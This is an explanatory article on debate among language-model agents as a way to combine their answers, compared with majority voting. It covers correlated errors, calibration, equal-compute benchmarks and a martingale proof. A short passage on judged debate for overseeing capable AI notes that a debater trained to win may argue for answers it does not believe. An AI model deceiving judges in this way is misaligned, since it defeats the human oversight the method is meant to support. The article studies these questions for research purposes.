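# Debate and argumentation as ways of combining AI agents' answers: convergence guarantees and confident agents that are wrong

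## Combining several agents' answers by debate

Debate is a way to combine the answers of several AI agents that disagree into one. The agents are usually large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Each gives its own answer, they argue, and the system takes the result as the group's answer. Using the best single agent or counting votes would take less computation, and much of the research on debate is about whether arguing improves on these simpler methods.

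Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what the abbreviation PGGB stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three gave a wrong answer rather than "I don't know", so no rule for choosing among their answers could have found the right one. On most questions at least one agent is right, and then the problem is to find out which.

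### Majority vote and shared errors

The simplest rule is the majority vote, in which each agent answers without seeing the others' answers and the most common answer is chosen. The mathematical argument for it is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern form, in which there are two possible answers, one of them correct, and every voter has the same probability p of being correct, where p is greater than one half. The voters are also independent, so knowing whether one is right doesn't help predict whether another is. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is correct rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches one. This happens because the share of correct votes in a large group is likely to be close to p, which is more than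 half. If p is below one half, a larger group is less likely to reach the correct answer.

If three independent agents are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that this figure rises to 93.8% with fourteen such agents.

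The gain depends on the margin of the vote. When the three agents agree, they are right 92.7% of the time (a 0.343 chance that all three are right against a 0.027 chance that all three are wrong). When they split two to one, the majority is right exactly 70% of the time, which is no better than asking one agent. Sasahara and his co-authors report the same pattern in the panel of fourteen, whose majority is right only 84.5% of the time when the vote is eight to six. A debate that turns every split into unanimity removes the margin, and with it a reader's best clue to which answers are unreliable.

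All of these figures assume that voters err independently, but language models are far from independent. Voters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes if they share evidence, concepts or methods, and models often share training data as well. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) studies stock-market predictions by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. It proves that, in its statistical model, the accuracy of a three-voter majority falls steadily from Condorcet's value, 3p² − 2p³, to a single voter's accuracy, p, as the correlation between the voters' errors rises from zero to one. If each agent is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time when errors are independent, but only 70% when they are perfectly correlated. The three real models had an error correlation of 0.96. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, while independent voters of the same accuracy would have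 reached 64.9%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. It compared 71 models on a set of four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they chose among the three wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so it is not clear that using better models makes the combined answer more accurate.

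Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used this kind of correlation to calculate an effective number of independent voters. If k models have an average error correlation of r, they carry about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. Nine models with r = 0.39 come to 2.2, and adding more models with the same correlation would never raise the figure above 2.6. On one set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the nine-model vote was right 72.0% of the time, while the simulation with independent voters predicted about 94%. Even unanimous votes were right only 90.9% of the time. The reference answers were the majority labels of a hundred human annotators, and Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree, so some answers counted as errors may be defensible readings. Ambiguity is a weaker explanation for errors on exam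 questions with a fixed correct option. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model.

Adding agents does not solve this problem. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports that, in its model of positively dependent errors, a committee's probability of error does not shrink to zero however large the committee grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more general theorem, in which voters depend on common evidence and the majority of a very large group is right about as often as that evidence points to the right answer.

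The Colombian benchmark also provides the best argument for trying something other than a vote, because on 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the fifteen models had the right answer. A vote counts answers and ignores the reasons for them, so it cannot pick out the one agent with a good reason. Debate is an attempt to take those reasons into account when combining the answers.

### Peer debate, judged debate and argument graphs

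In peer debate, usually called multi-agent debate, the participants are equals. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes the standard procedure. Each agent first answers the question alone. In the next round, it receives the question again with the previous answers and reasons of some or all of the other agents, and keeps or revises its answer. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds, commonly two to five, and the system then takes a vote among the final answers. The first protocol of this kind used copies of a single model, and later ones mix different models or give the agents different roles.

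People use peer debate mainly to get more accurate answers. Because it ends in a vote, it can beat a single agent even if the discussion doesn't help, so a fair test has to compare it with a vote on the agents' first answers. Choi and his co-authors made that comparison and attribute most of the usual gain in accuracy to the vote.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed judged debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements to defend their own answer or attack the other's. A judge, who is human in the proposal, reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), and training rewards each debater for winning. The judge only has to decide which side made the better case, and need not be able to answer the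 question unaided. After training, a user can take a debater's opening answer and skip the debate.

Peer debate is designed to let agents revise their answers, but in the game that Irving and his co-authors describe, a debater who drops its line of argument for another one has conceded and should lose.

To build an argument graph, a person or a language model writes down the arguments and draws an arrow from each argument to any argument it attacks. Some versions also have arrows for support. A fixed rule then determines which arguments to accept, without any conversation. Suppose argument A is that a witness saw the suspect at the scene, B is that the witness was not wearing her glasses, and C is that she was wearing contact lenses. B attacks A, and C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so a typical rule accepts C, rejects B and accepts A. Anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same result.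 But the rule uses only the arguments and arrows it is given, so if C is false and nobody has written down an objection to it, the rule still accepts C, and accepts A because of it.

### Settling, consensus and convergence to the truth

Descriptions of debate often use "convergence" for three different things. Agents settle when they stop changing their answers, even if they still disagree. They reach consensus when they all give the same answer, whether or not it is correct. They converge to the truth, which is a much stronger property, when the probability that the group's answer is correct rises towards one. In Condorcet's theorem, this probability rises as voters are added. The goal in debate is for it to rise with more rounds, which requires a separate argument.

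Suppose three agents debate whether 91 is prime. Two say confidently that it is. The third says it is not, but doesn't name a factor. After reading the others' answers, it switches to theirs, and in the next round no agent changes its answer. The debate has converged to a consensus that is wrong, since 91 is 7 × 13.

Some theoretical guarantees about debate concern the process itself. Choi et al. model agents that update numerical beliefs by counting their neighbours' answers. They prove that belief in the correct answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after each round equals its value before that round. The result applies to any agents that update as the model assumes, but experiments are needed to show how closely real language models follow it.

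Other guarantees concern an equilibrium, a situation in which no participant could do better by changing its own strategy alone. Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters will tell the truth at equilibrium. That describes where ideal players would end up but leaves open whether training gets them there. Irving and colleagues treat successful training as a separate hope, which could fail if, for example, agents learn to be honest, forget how to defend themselves against dishonesty, and then lose to dishonest opponents. An equilibrium result is of limited use for a debater that is mistaken, since it assumes that everyone is already playing as well as possible.

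### Confident hallucinators

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines a hallucination as a plausible but false statement that a model produces with confidence. Hallucinations come partly from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of existing text. A model can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns, but it can only guess a stranger's birthday if it has seen the date once or never. Grading also contributes, because most tests give no credit for "I don't know", which makes guessing the better policy. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Judged by accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, although it made almost three times as many errors.

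Guessing would do less harm in a group if agents reported how sure they were and the reports were reliable. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models and found an average stated confidence of 88% and an average accuracy of 79%. The gap was widest on hard questions. When the models had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, their confidence averaged 34%, but they were right only about 10% of the time. On easy tests, most of the models were underconfident.

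Accuracy is a poor guide to calibration. The most accurate of the fifteen models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Differences in calibration make it harder to combine models' answers. In a small chart-reading quiz in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro both reported an average confidence of about 98%, but the OpenAI model was right 97% of the time and the Google model 84%. Anthropic's Fable 5 was also right 97% of the time, but reported an average confidence of only 89%. An agent that relied on stated confidence would have trusted Google's model about as much as OpenAI's and more than Anthropic's, although Google's was the least accurate of the three.

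A confident hallucinator states a false answer as if it were sure, without intending to deceive. Good calibration makes such agents rarer but cannot eliminate them, since even a perfectly calibrated agent is wrong on one in twenty of the answers it gives with 95% confidence. A deliberate deceiver knows the correct answer, or at least doubts the one it gives, and argues for a falsehood because it gains by doing so. The two can look identical in a single message, but several rounds may reveal a difference, because a deceiver can tailor its arguments to its audience and stay consistent, while a hallucinator that is guessing may contradict itself. For example, when OpenAI asked a chatbot for the title of one researcher's dissertation, it gave three different titles, all wrong. Asking again helps less when the agent holds a stable misconception, and even less when the other agents share it. Judged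 debate can also introduce deception, because a debater rewarded in training for winning may have reason to defend an answer it would not give if asked privately.

Debate rests on the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. Irving and his co-authors make this the central claim of their proposal, and they add that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. It holds for the claim that 91 is prime, which an agent can refute by writing "7 × 13". But false claims can still be persuasive. Many have no refutation that short, and agents and judges also respond to things that may be unrelated to truth, such as a confident tone or the number of others who agree. The third agent in the example gave way to two colleagues who were wrong but sounded sure, and it would have done the same if they had been right.

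## Copies of one model that debate, compared with a simple vote

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the peer-debate protocol that most later studies test. The agents are copies of one model that get the same question and have no private information. They disagree only because the model's word choice is partly random, so its answer can differ each time.

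### One run of the protocol

Suppose three agents have to work out 4 + 6 × 5 + 12 − 18 / 3. Each first solves the problem alone and writes out its steps. The first agent multiplies before it adds and gets 40, which is correct. The other two add 4 and 6 first, multiply the sum by 5, and get 56. A majority vote at this point would return 56.

In a debate, the system then sends each agent the full solutions of the other two. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) reuses the original wording of this message, which lists the other agents' solutions with an instruction to use them "as additional advice" and write an updated response. The message includes no instruction to look for mistakes and no hint about who is right. The agent's own earlier solution stays in the conversation. Every agent then writes a new solution, and the exchange repeats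 until the final vote.

Ideally, the two mistaken agents will see the correct multiplication and switch to 40. But the first agent also sees two solutions that agree on 56 and may switch to that answer, and both kinds of switch happen in real debates.

Du and colleagues tested the protocol mainly on GPT-3.5, with three agents and two rounds. They reported gains on arithmetic, school mathematics, factual questions and writing short biographies. Their baselines were a single agent, a single agent that reviews its own answer and, on the reasoning tasks only, a majority vote. The vote used fewer model calls than the debate, so the comparison could not separate the effect of the agents' arguments from the effect of more attempts.

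Liang and colleagues proposed a more adversarial variant in the same month, in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023). They were worried that a model reviewing its own work rarely gives up its first idea, so they instructed the debaters to oppose each other. A judge model manages the exchange and settles on an answer.

### Re-tests against a vote

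*Should we be going MAD?* (Smit et al., 2024) found that debate did no better than good single-agent methods and that its results depended heavily on its settings. Zhang et al., in *Stop overvaluing multi-agent debate* (2025), objected that researchers often compare a new debate method only with one direct answer from one model. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-analysed the tables in both papers to compare debate with repeated sampling, in which one model answers the question several times independently and the most common answer wins. For copies of a single model, this is the same as a majority vote. Debate beat repeated sampling in 21% of the comparisons from Smit et al. and 19% of those from Zhang et al.

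Choi and colleagues ran the most detailed of the early re-tests. They used five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, then five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, both small models from 2024. The seven benchmarks covered arithmetic, school mathematics (GSM8K), professional medicine, formal logic, sentence completion (HellaSwag), common sense (CommonsenseQA) and choosing the more helpful or less harmful of two texts (HH-RLHF).

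They also varied which answers each agent reads. In decentralised debate, every agent reads all the others' answers. In sparse debate, each agent reads only some of them, which saves computation. In centralised debate, one agent collects the answers and writes the updated response for the group. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, after two, three and five rounds of revision.

| Pattern | Qwen, 2 rounds | Qwen, 3 | Qwen, 5 | Llama, 2 rounds | Llama, 3 | Llama, 5 |
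|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 73.8 | 71.1 | 70.5 | 69.3 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| Sparse | 73.3 | 72.2 | 71.6 | 69.9 | 67.9 | 67.5 |
| Centralised | 65.5 | 66.1 | 66.7 | 60.9 | 60.5 | 56.7 |

A single Qwen agent averaged 72.1%, and a vote among the five agents' first answers averaged 76.9%. For Llama the figures were 62.0% and 72.4%. The vote beat every form of debate with both models, and after three rounds the decentralised Qwen debaters did worse than a single agent. The paper offers its theorem that debate leaves expected accuracy unchanged as the explanation for why the extra rounds don't help.

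Qwen's vote has the higher average only because of the two mathematics benchmarks, though. It scored 99% on arithmetic, against 76% for two-round decentralised debate, and 94% on GSM8K, against 88.7%. Among the other five benchmarks, debate led on common sense (85.7% to 83.0%), medicine (80.5% to 79.4%), formal logic (55.6% to 54.0%) and the choice between texts (49.7% to 48.7%), and tied on sentence completion. Averaged over these five, debate leads by a little over one point.

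Debate's leads over the vote were small, at 8 questions out of 300 on common sense and 3 out of 272 in medicine. Neither method did better than chance at choosing between two texts. The lead in formal logic is doubtful, because another table in the paper gives the same debate 52.4%, which is below the vote's score. With Llama, debate led only in formal logic, by one question, and in the choice between texts.

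The researchers also tried two fixes to the protocol. In one, an agent keeps its answer whenever it matches the previous round's majority, and in the other, each agent adopts the majority answer 30% of the time. Both raised the two-round Qwen average to about 76%, still just below a simple vote without debate.

Part of the disagreement with the original results may come from how researchers extracted the agents' answers. A program has to find the final answer in each agent's text, and it can miss a correct one. Choi et al. found that changing the extraction method reversed the ranking on GSM8K. With Du et al.'s method, debate got 75.3% and the vote 67.0%. When Choi et al. told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, debate got 88.7% and the vote 94.0%.

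### Equal computation

A debate uses much more computation than a single answer, and models are usually more accurate when they have more attempts. A fair test therefore compares debate with other methods that use the same amount of computation.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works out how many independent answers cost as much as one debate. Costs are in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. With K agents and T rounds, counting the first answers as a round, the debate costs as much as

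KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent answers. The first term counts the answers that the agents write. The second counts the answers they have to read from one another after the first round, and r is the answer's share of the tokens in a single attempt (the question takes up the rest). Three agents that debate for two rounds write six answers. If question and answer are equally long, r is one half and the reading adds the equivalent of three more. The fair opponent for this debate is a vote among nine answers, and a vote among three would be too weak.

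If a vote uses less computation than a debate and ties or beats it, the debate has shown no advantage. If the debate wins, the result is open, because a larger vote might have caught up. The vote in Choi's experiments uses only the answers that the debaters wrote before the debate, so it always takes less computation. Two-round decentralised debate failed to beat the vote in eight of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark. In the other six, debate had the small leads described above, and those results remain open.

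Researchers have since run tests with more similar budgets. In a test by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated for three rounds on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. They got 56.7% right and used about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote among 16 independent answers got 58.1% right and used about 14,000 tokens per question. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points in favour of the vote to 3.5 points in favour of debate, so either method could have a small advantage.

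Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested far more models, 23 in all, each with downloadable weights. Many were recent, including several trained to reason at length before answering. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, and the control was a vote among nine independent answers. Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 6.6 on the general-knowledge exam MMLU and 5.7 on CommonsenseQA. It matched the vote on GSM8K and MMLU but scored 2.3 points lower on CommonsenseQA. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens as the vote, because the agents kept rereading one another, and took 1.6 times as long.

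The debaters in this experiment did correct one another, changing a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%. That ratio is better than a theory in which gains and losses cancel would predict, but a vote over the same number of attempts did just as well. On biographies, debate did much worse than nine independent drafts, with 55.6% of checkable claims correct against 64.6%, although part of that gap comes from pooling more drafts before scoring.

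Ferreira's team gave each debating copy a different, deliberately odd persona, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by about four points. Three nearly identical personas lowered it even more, which suggests that the drop came from playing a role rather than from the differences between the roles. Choi et al. got better results with relevant professions. A team that included a doctor and a psychologist scored 84.2% on medical questions after two rounds of debate, against 82.4% for a vote among the same personas.

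Small technical faults can change the result of comparisons this close. In some of Ferreira's runs, the debate transcript exceeded the model's context window, and the agents returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. Fixing this reduced debate's apparent deficit from 1.8 points to almost nothing. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, some models were cut off mid-reasoning when they answered alone, which favored debate. Debate led by about three points before these models were given room to finish. Afterward, debate scored 54.3% and the vote 54.9%.

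The main result in favour of debate comes from Wunderlich and colleagues, who tested Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model from 2024, on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. One answer with step-by-step reasoning was right 64.3% of the time. Repeated sampling reached 68.7% with ten answers, and debate reached 70.0% with four agents and two rounds, with comparable compute. Debate's lead over repeated sampling is 13 questions, or 1.3 points. Each figure has a margin of error of almost three points and is the best result from several configurations. The lead is well within Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's interval, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

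The two studies also measure computation differently. Wunderlich and colleagues estimate running time, and a model reads text much faster than it writes it. A debate's long transcripts therefore matter less in their estimate than they would in a token count. In the same case, someone who pays by the token might prefer the vote while someone waiting for the answer might prefer the debate.

Even in this more favourable study, debate needed a fairly large amount of computation to come out ahead. Repeated sampling was the best choice up to about three times the computation of one answer. Debate overtook it only in configurations with more agents than rounds, and the best results always came from two rounds. Extra computation helped most on hard questions, where accuracy rose from 8.4% to 17.4%, but that figure is an average over all the methods and doesn't isolate the effect on debate. The best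 method overall, at 71.4%, was a "mixture of agents", in which several models write answers, further layers of models merge them, and a last model writes the final version. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, however, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that a simpler version of this method scored seven points lower than repeated sampling.

*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), which also compares the two methods on open-weight models, reports a slight average lead for debate, with many wins and losses that cancel out. Across the equal-budget results, debate and voting score within a few points of each other on most tasks with a fixed answer, and neither wins consistently.

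### Voting or talking until enough agents agree

Agents can discuss a question until enough of them accept the same answer, instead of voting after a fixed number of rounds. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared four voting rules with three agreement rules, which required more than half of the agents, more than two thirds, or all of them. The agents were three copies of Llama 3 8B with different expert personas. They held discussions under both kinds of rule, so the study did not compare debate with a vote among independent answers.

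Agreement rules did better on knowledge questions, by 2.3 points on MMLU, 4.9 on MMLU-Pro and 1.3 on GPQA. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that repeated checking by several agents catches individual errors. Voting did better on reasoning tasks, by 26.4 points on murder mysteries and 13.1 on reading comprehension, but only 0.2 on questions that need several steps of inference. In reading comprehension, however, agreement rules were better at recognising questions that the text does not answer.

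The comparison is flawed because the decision rule and the length of the discussion changed together. Agents could vote only after their third turn, while an agreement rule could end the discussion earlier. Voting groups talked for 3.4 rounds on average and agreement groups for 1.4. One voting rule let agents approve as many answers as they liked. They tended to approve all of them, and 59% of the discussions ended without a decision.

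Kaesberg et al. also found that accuracy improved by up to 3.3 points when every agent had to draft an answer alone before reading the others' answers. Adding agents helped slightly, while adding rounds before the vote mostly hurt slightly. Choi's group and Wunderlich's group reached similar conclusions, finding that several independent attempts are useful but long discussions rarely are.

### Larger and newer models

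Most of this evidence comes from models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models partly because they still make mistakes on standard tests. A frontier model that already answers nearly every question correctly leaves debate almost nothing to improve. None of the equal-budget tests above includes a frontier model, and Wunderlich et al. did not test models trained to reason at length.

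Debate needs a fair baseline with any model, since a stronger one can also answer several times and vote, but the size of the difference between debate and voting may vary by model. Choi's group found almost no gap with larger models. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote was ahead of two-round debate by 0.3 points on both benchmarks they tried. With three copies of GPT-4 and a single round of revision, debate scored within one point of the vote on all four benchmarks, slightly ahead on common sense and slightly behind on arithmetic.

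More capable models might use debate better. The harm from personas shrank as models improved, and Llama 4 Scout, the largest of the 23 models Ferreira et al. tested, did better with debating personas than with a vote on MMLU (87% to 83%) and CommonsenseQA (91% to 89%). But this result comes from one model, with 100 questions per test. Ferreira et al. also found that long reasoning by a single model, followed by a vote, raised accuracy more than anything else they tried. A model that checks and revises its own work at length may already get much of the benefit of debating its copies.

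Newer models may also be less likely to change their answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had GPT-5.6 and other recent models debate 50 questions of political and social opinion. Instructions to be friendly or hostile strongly changed how much agreement the models expressed, but in every type of group, the models ended with their initial option more than 90% of the time. Opinion questions have no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show whether the models were right to keep theirs. If they change their answers as rarely on factual questions, a vote after the debate will usually give the same result as a vote before it.

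## A proof that debate leaves expected accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues prove their martingale theorem for idealised agents that count one another's answers. The proof is a few lines long, and its assumptions show what would have to change for debate to help.

### Agents that count answers

A question has K possible answers, one of which is correct. Each agent holds a positive weight for every answer, which works like a number of past observations in that answer's favour. When K is 2, an agent with weights 200 and 100 favours the first answer in the same proportion as an agent with weights 2 and 1, but is much harder to persuade.

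To answer, the agent first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with those weights (a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one), then uses them to draw an answer. The first step represents the model's uncertainty about the question, and the second represents the randomness in its choice of words. For a single answer, the agent picks each option with probability equal to that option's share of the total weight. The correct answer's share, p, is both the agent's belief in that answer and the probability that the agent's next answer is right.

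After each round, an agent reads its own and its neighbours' answers and adds one to an answer's weight each time that answer appears, regardless of the reasons given for it. If two of three agents chose the first answer and one chose the second, weights of 2 and 1 become 4 and 2. This update follows from Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising beliefs on new evidence, when the agent treats every answer as a fresh observation.

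### The two theorems

The theorem about voting concerns N identical agents that answer independently. It assumes that the correct answer has the largest weight, and Δ is the gap between the belief in it and the belief in its closest rival. If N is greater than K/Δ², the vote is right with probability at least

1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²),

which approaches one as N grows. Condorcet's voters each had to be right more than half the time. Here 30% is enough, provided that every wrong answer is less popular.

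The bound is of little use for small groups. With two possible answers and p = 2/3, it applies only to groups of 19 or more. A companion bound covers groups of any size when p is above one half, but for three agents with p = 2/3 it guarantees a success rate of only 15%, while the true rate is 74%.

The theorem about debate has one condition, which is that an agent's belief in the correct answer equals the average belief of its neighbours (counting itself). Suppose the agent has total weight S and reads n answers. Its weight on the correct answer is Sp. Each neighbour is right with a probability equal to its own belief, so the expected number of right answers is the sum of those beliefs, which is np under the condition. The total weight afterwards is S + n, whatever the answers are. The expected new belief is therefore

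(Sp + np) / (S + n) = p.

If the condition holds in every round, the belief is a martingale. Identical agents that all read one another meet the condition because they start with the same weights and add the same counts, so they stay identical. An agent that rereads only its own answers also meets it.

This result can fail in other arrangements. Choi and colleagues give an example with three agents in a line, where the two at the ends cannot read each other. Each starts with one count for the right answer and one for the wrong answer, and only the first agent answers correctly. After they update, their beliefs in the right answer are 1/2, 2/5 and 1/4. The middle agent's belief of 0.40 is above the three-agent average of 0.383, so it is expected to fall slightly in the next round. In a ring, individual beliefs can drift in the same way, but the average belief cannot, because the same number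 of agents read each answer.

### One round with three agents

Suppose three identical agents all read one another's answers, and each starts with weight 2 on the right answer and 1 on the wrong one, so each is right with probability 2/3. The number of right answers in the first round determines the belief all three hold afterwards, and so how likely a second vote is to be right.

| Right answers in the first round | Probability | Belief afterwards | Chance that the next vote is right |
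|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/27 | 1/3 | 0.259 |
| 1 | 6/27 | 1/2 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 12/27 | 2/3 | 0.741 |
| 3 | 8/27 | 5/6 | 0.926 |

The average of the new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is 2/3, as the theorem requires. But the probability that the vote is right falls from 20/27, or 0.741, before the exchange to 0.724 afterwards.

The vote loses accuracy because a fall in belief lowers its accuracy more than an equal rise increases it. Raising belief from 2/3 to 5/6 adds 0.185 to the vote's accuracy, while lowering it to 1/2 subtracts 0.241. The loss can also be explained by correlated errors. The agents were independent before the exchange, but afterwards they have all read the same three answers. Each is still right two thirds of the time, but their errors now have a correlation of 1/12, and a vote is less accurate when voters err together. The vote's accuracy falls to 0.718 after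 two rounds and 0.712 after five.

If the wrong answer has the larger weight, the same arithmetic shows that debate makes the vote more accurate. With weights of 1 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, the vote is right with probability 0.259 before the exchange and 0.276 after it. The theorem fixes each agent's expected belief, but the accuracy of the vote can still rise or fall. It therefore does not rule out that debate beats a vote, although later papers sometimes summarise it as doing so.

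In *Breaking the Martingale Curse*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested debate only on questions that a single agent consistently fails. Five agents voting got 14.0% of these right, and five agents debating got 22.1%. The neutral model predicts some gain of this kind when the majority starts out wrong. The gains of more than 15 points on two of the six benchmarks look too large for the model alone to explain, while the gains on two others were about one point or less. In practice, nobody knows beforehand which questions the majority will get wrong, and the model predicts a loss on questions where the majority starts out right.

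### Settling on a random limit

A martingale that stays between fixed bounds always converges. Beliefs lie between 0 and 1, so in this model they converge in every debate, but not necessarily to the truth.

The classic example is Pólya's urn, which Choi and colleagues point out is closely related to their model. The urn starts with two white balls and one black ball. A ball is drawn at random and put back with another of the same colour, and this is repeated. The share of white balls settles in every run, but at a different value each time. The average over many runs is 2/3, but one run in four settles below one half. An agent that rereads only its own answers behaves exactly like this urn, with white balls as right answers and black balls as wrong ones.

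When three debating agents add three balls at a time, their shared belief also settles at a value that varies from run to run, with an average of 2/3 and a standard deviation of about 0.21. Early rounds matter most because the urn still holds few balls. The first round can move the belief by as much as 1/3, but the hundredth moves it by less than 0.01. A few unlucky answers at the start can therefore leave the group permanently leaning towards the wrong answer.

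Only the agents' beliefs settle in this model, not their answers. Agents whose belief in the correct answer has settled at 0.6 still answer wrongly 40% of the time, so the model guarantees neither consensus nor convergence to the truth.

### How well real agents fit the model

Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of five Qwen agents from the first round of debate to the fifth. Accuracy stayed at 80.2% on medicine and rose from 82.3% to 83.4% on common sense, but it fell from 77.4% to 72.9% on GSM8K and from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. They describe the curves as essentially flat, which is true of medicine and nearly true of common sense, but not of GSM8K or formal logic.

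The series also appears to leave out the first exchange. A single Qwen agent scored 81.4% on arithmetic, while the five agents averaged 54.0% in round one. If their first answers were about as good as the single agent's, reading one another's answers lowered their accuracy by about 27 points in one exchange. Replies cut off at the 512-token limit may explain part of the drop, but a process that leaves expected accuracy unchanged does not explain it.

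A more direct test supports the theorem better. The researchers paused debates on formal logic, reran the next round five times from the same point, and compared the average accuracy of the reruns with the accuracy before that round. Across six comparisons, accuracy changed by 0.5 to 2.3 points, rising in five of them. This is close to no change, but the test covered only one benchmark and two small models.

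The model's strongest assumption is that agents count answers and ignore the quality of the reasons. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) describes an experiment that can test this. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro and disagreed on 1,048 of them. Each agent then answered the disputed questions again under three separate conditions: reconsidering alone, seeing only the others' answers, and seeing their full reasoning. If agents only counted answers, the last two conditions would give the same results. When agents reconsidered alone, their answers were stable in only 3,277 of 5,200 disputed cases (63%), so some of the revisions that look like the effect of other agents' arguments would have happened anyway.

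Other evidence also suggests that a debate contains more information than its vote count. *Minority Sentinel* (He, 2026) reports debates among three different language models on six benchmarks. When the models split, the minority was right about a quarter of the time. A small statistical classifier trained on features of the debate logs decided when to overrule the majority, and 81.2% of its reversals were correct. A language model that judged the same debates accepted more of the correct minority answers than the classifier did, but overall it lost more right answers than it gained. An agent that reads a debate may therefore weigh the useful information in it poorly.

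The other main assumption is symmetry, which Choi and colleagues partly relax. They let agents hold different beliefs and pool all the weights in the group. They show that the right answer's share of the pool is a martingale if every agent reads every other and all have the same total weight, meaning that no agent is more stubborn than another.

Expected accuracy can change when one agent is much more stubborn than the others. Suppose two agents have the usual weights of 2 and 1, and a third is almost sure of a wrong answer, with weight 1 on the right answer and 19 on the wrong one. The three agents' average accuracy falls from 46.1% to 41.0% after one round, because the third agent hardly moves while the other two move towards it. If the third agent's weights are reversed, the average rises from 76.1% to 78.4%. A group like this moves towards its most stubborn member's answer, so debate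 helps only if that answer is right.

The model also requires a fixed list of possible answers. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) argues that the theorem therefore does not cover creative writing, where no such list exists and a judge scores quality on a continuous scale. Choi and colleagues suggest grouping similar texts and counting the groups. In their test on 30 news articles, summary quality hardly changed over three rounds, but the sample was small and the measure was word overlap with a reference summary.

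### Updates that favour the right answer

Debate might raise expected accuracy if the protocol biased agents' updates towards the correct answer. Choi and colleagues first tried this with an "oracle" that knows the correct answers. Once an agent answers correctly, the oracle locks that answer in, so later rounds can change only wrong answers. After five rounds the Qwen agents averaged 82.9% accuracy, against about 71% for ordinary debate and 76.9% for the vote without debate. On formal logic, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 68.3%.

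The oracle's score overstates what good arguments could achieve. Locking would raise accuracy even if the agents never read one another's answers, because each agent gets several attempts and keeps its first correct answer. On the task of choosing between two texts, where the agents do no better than chance without the oracle, the oracle reached 59.7%.

The two practical versions treat the majority's answer as correct, and agents keep or copy it. After five rounds, the versions averaged 75.2% and 75.8%, slightly less than after two rounds.

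Copying the majority helps only when the majority tends to be right. In a group of three where each agent is right with probability 2/3, an agent that copies the majority 30% of the time, and otherwise answers from its own belief, raises its accuracy from 66.7% to 68.9%. If each agent is right with probability 0.4, the same copying lowers its accuracy from 40% to 38.6%. These rules therefore reinforce the majority's answer whether it is right or wrong.

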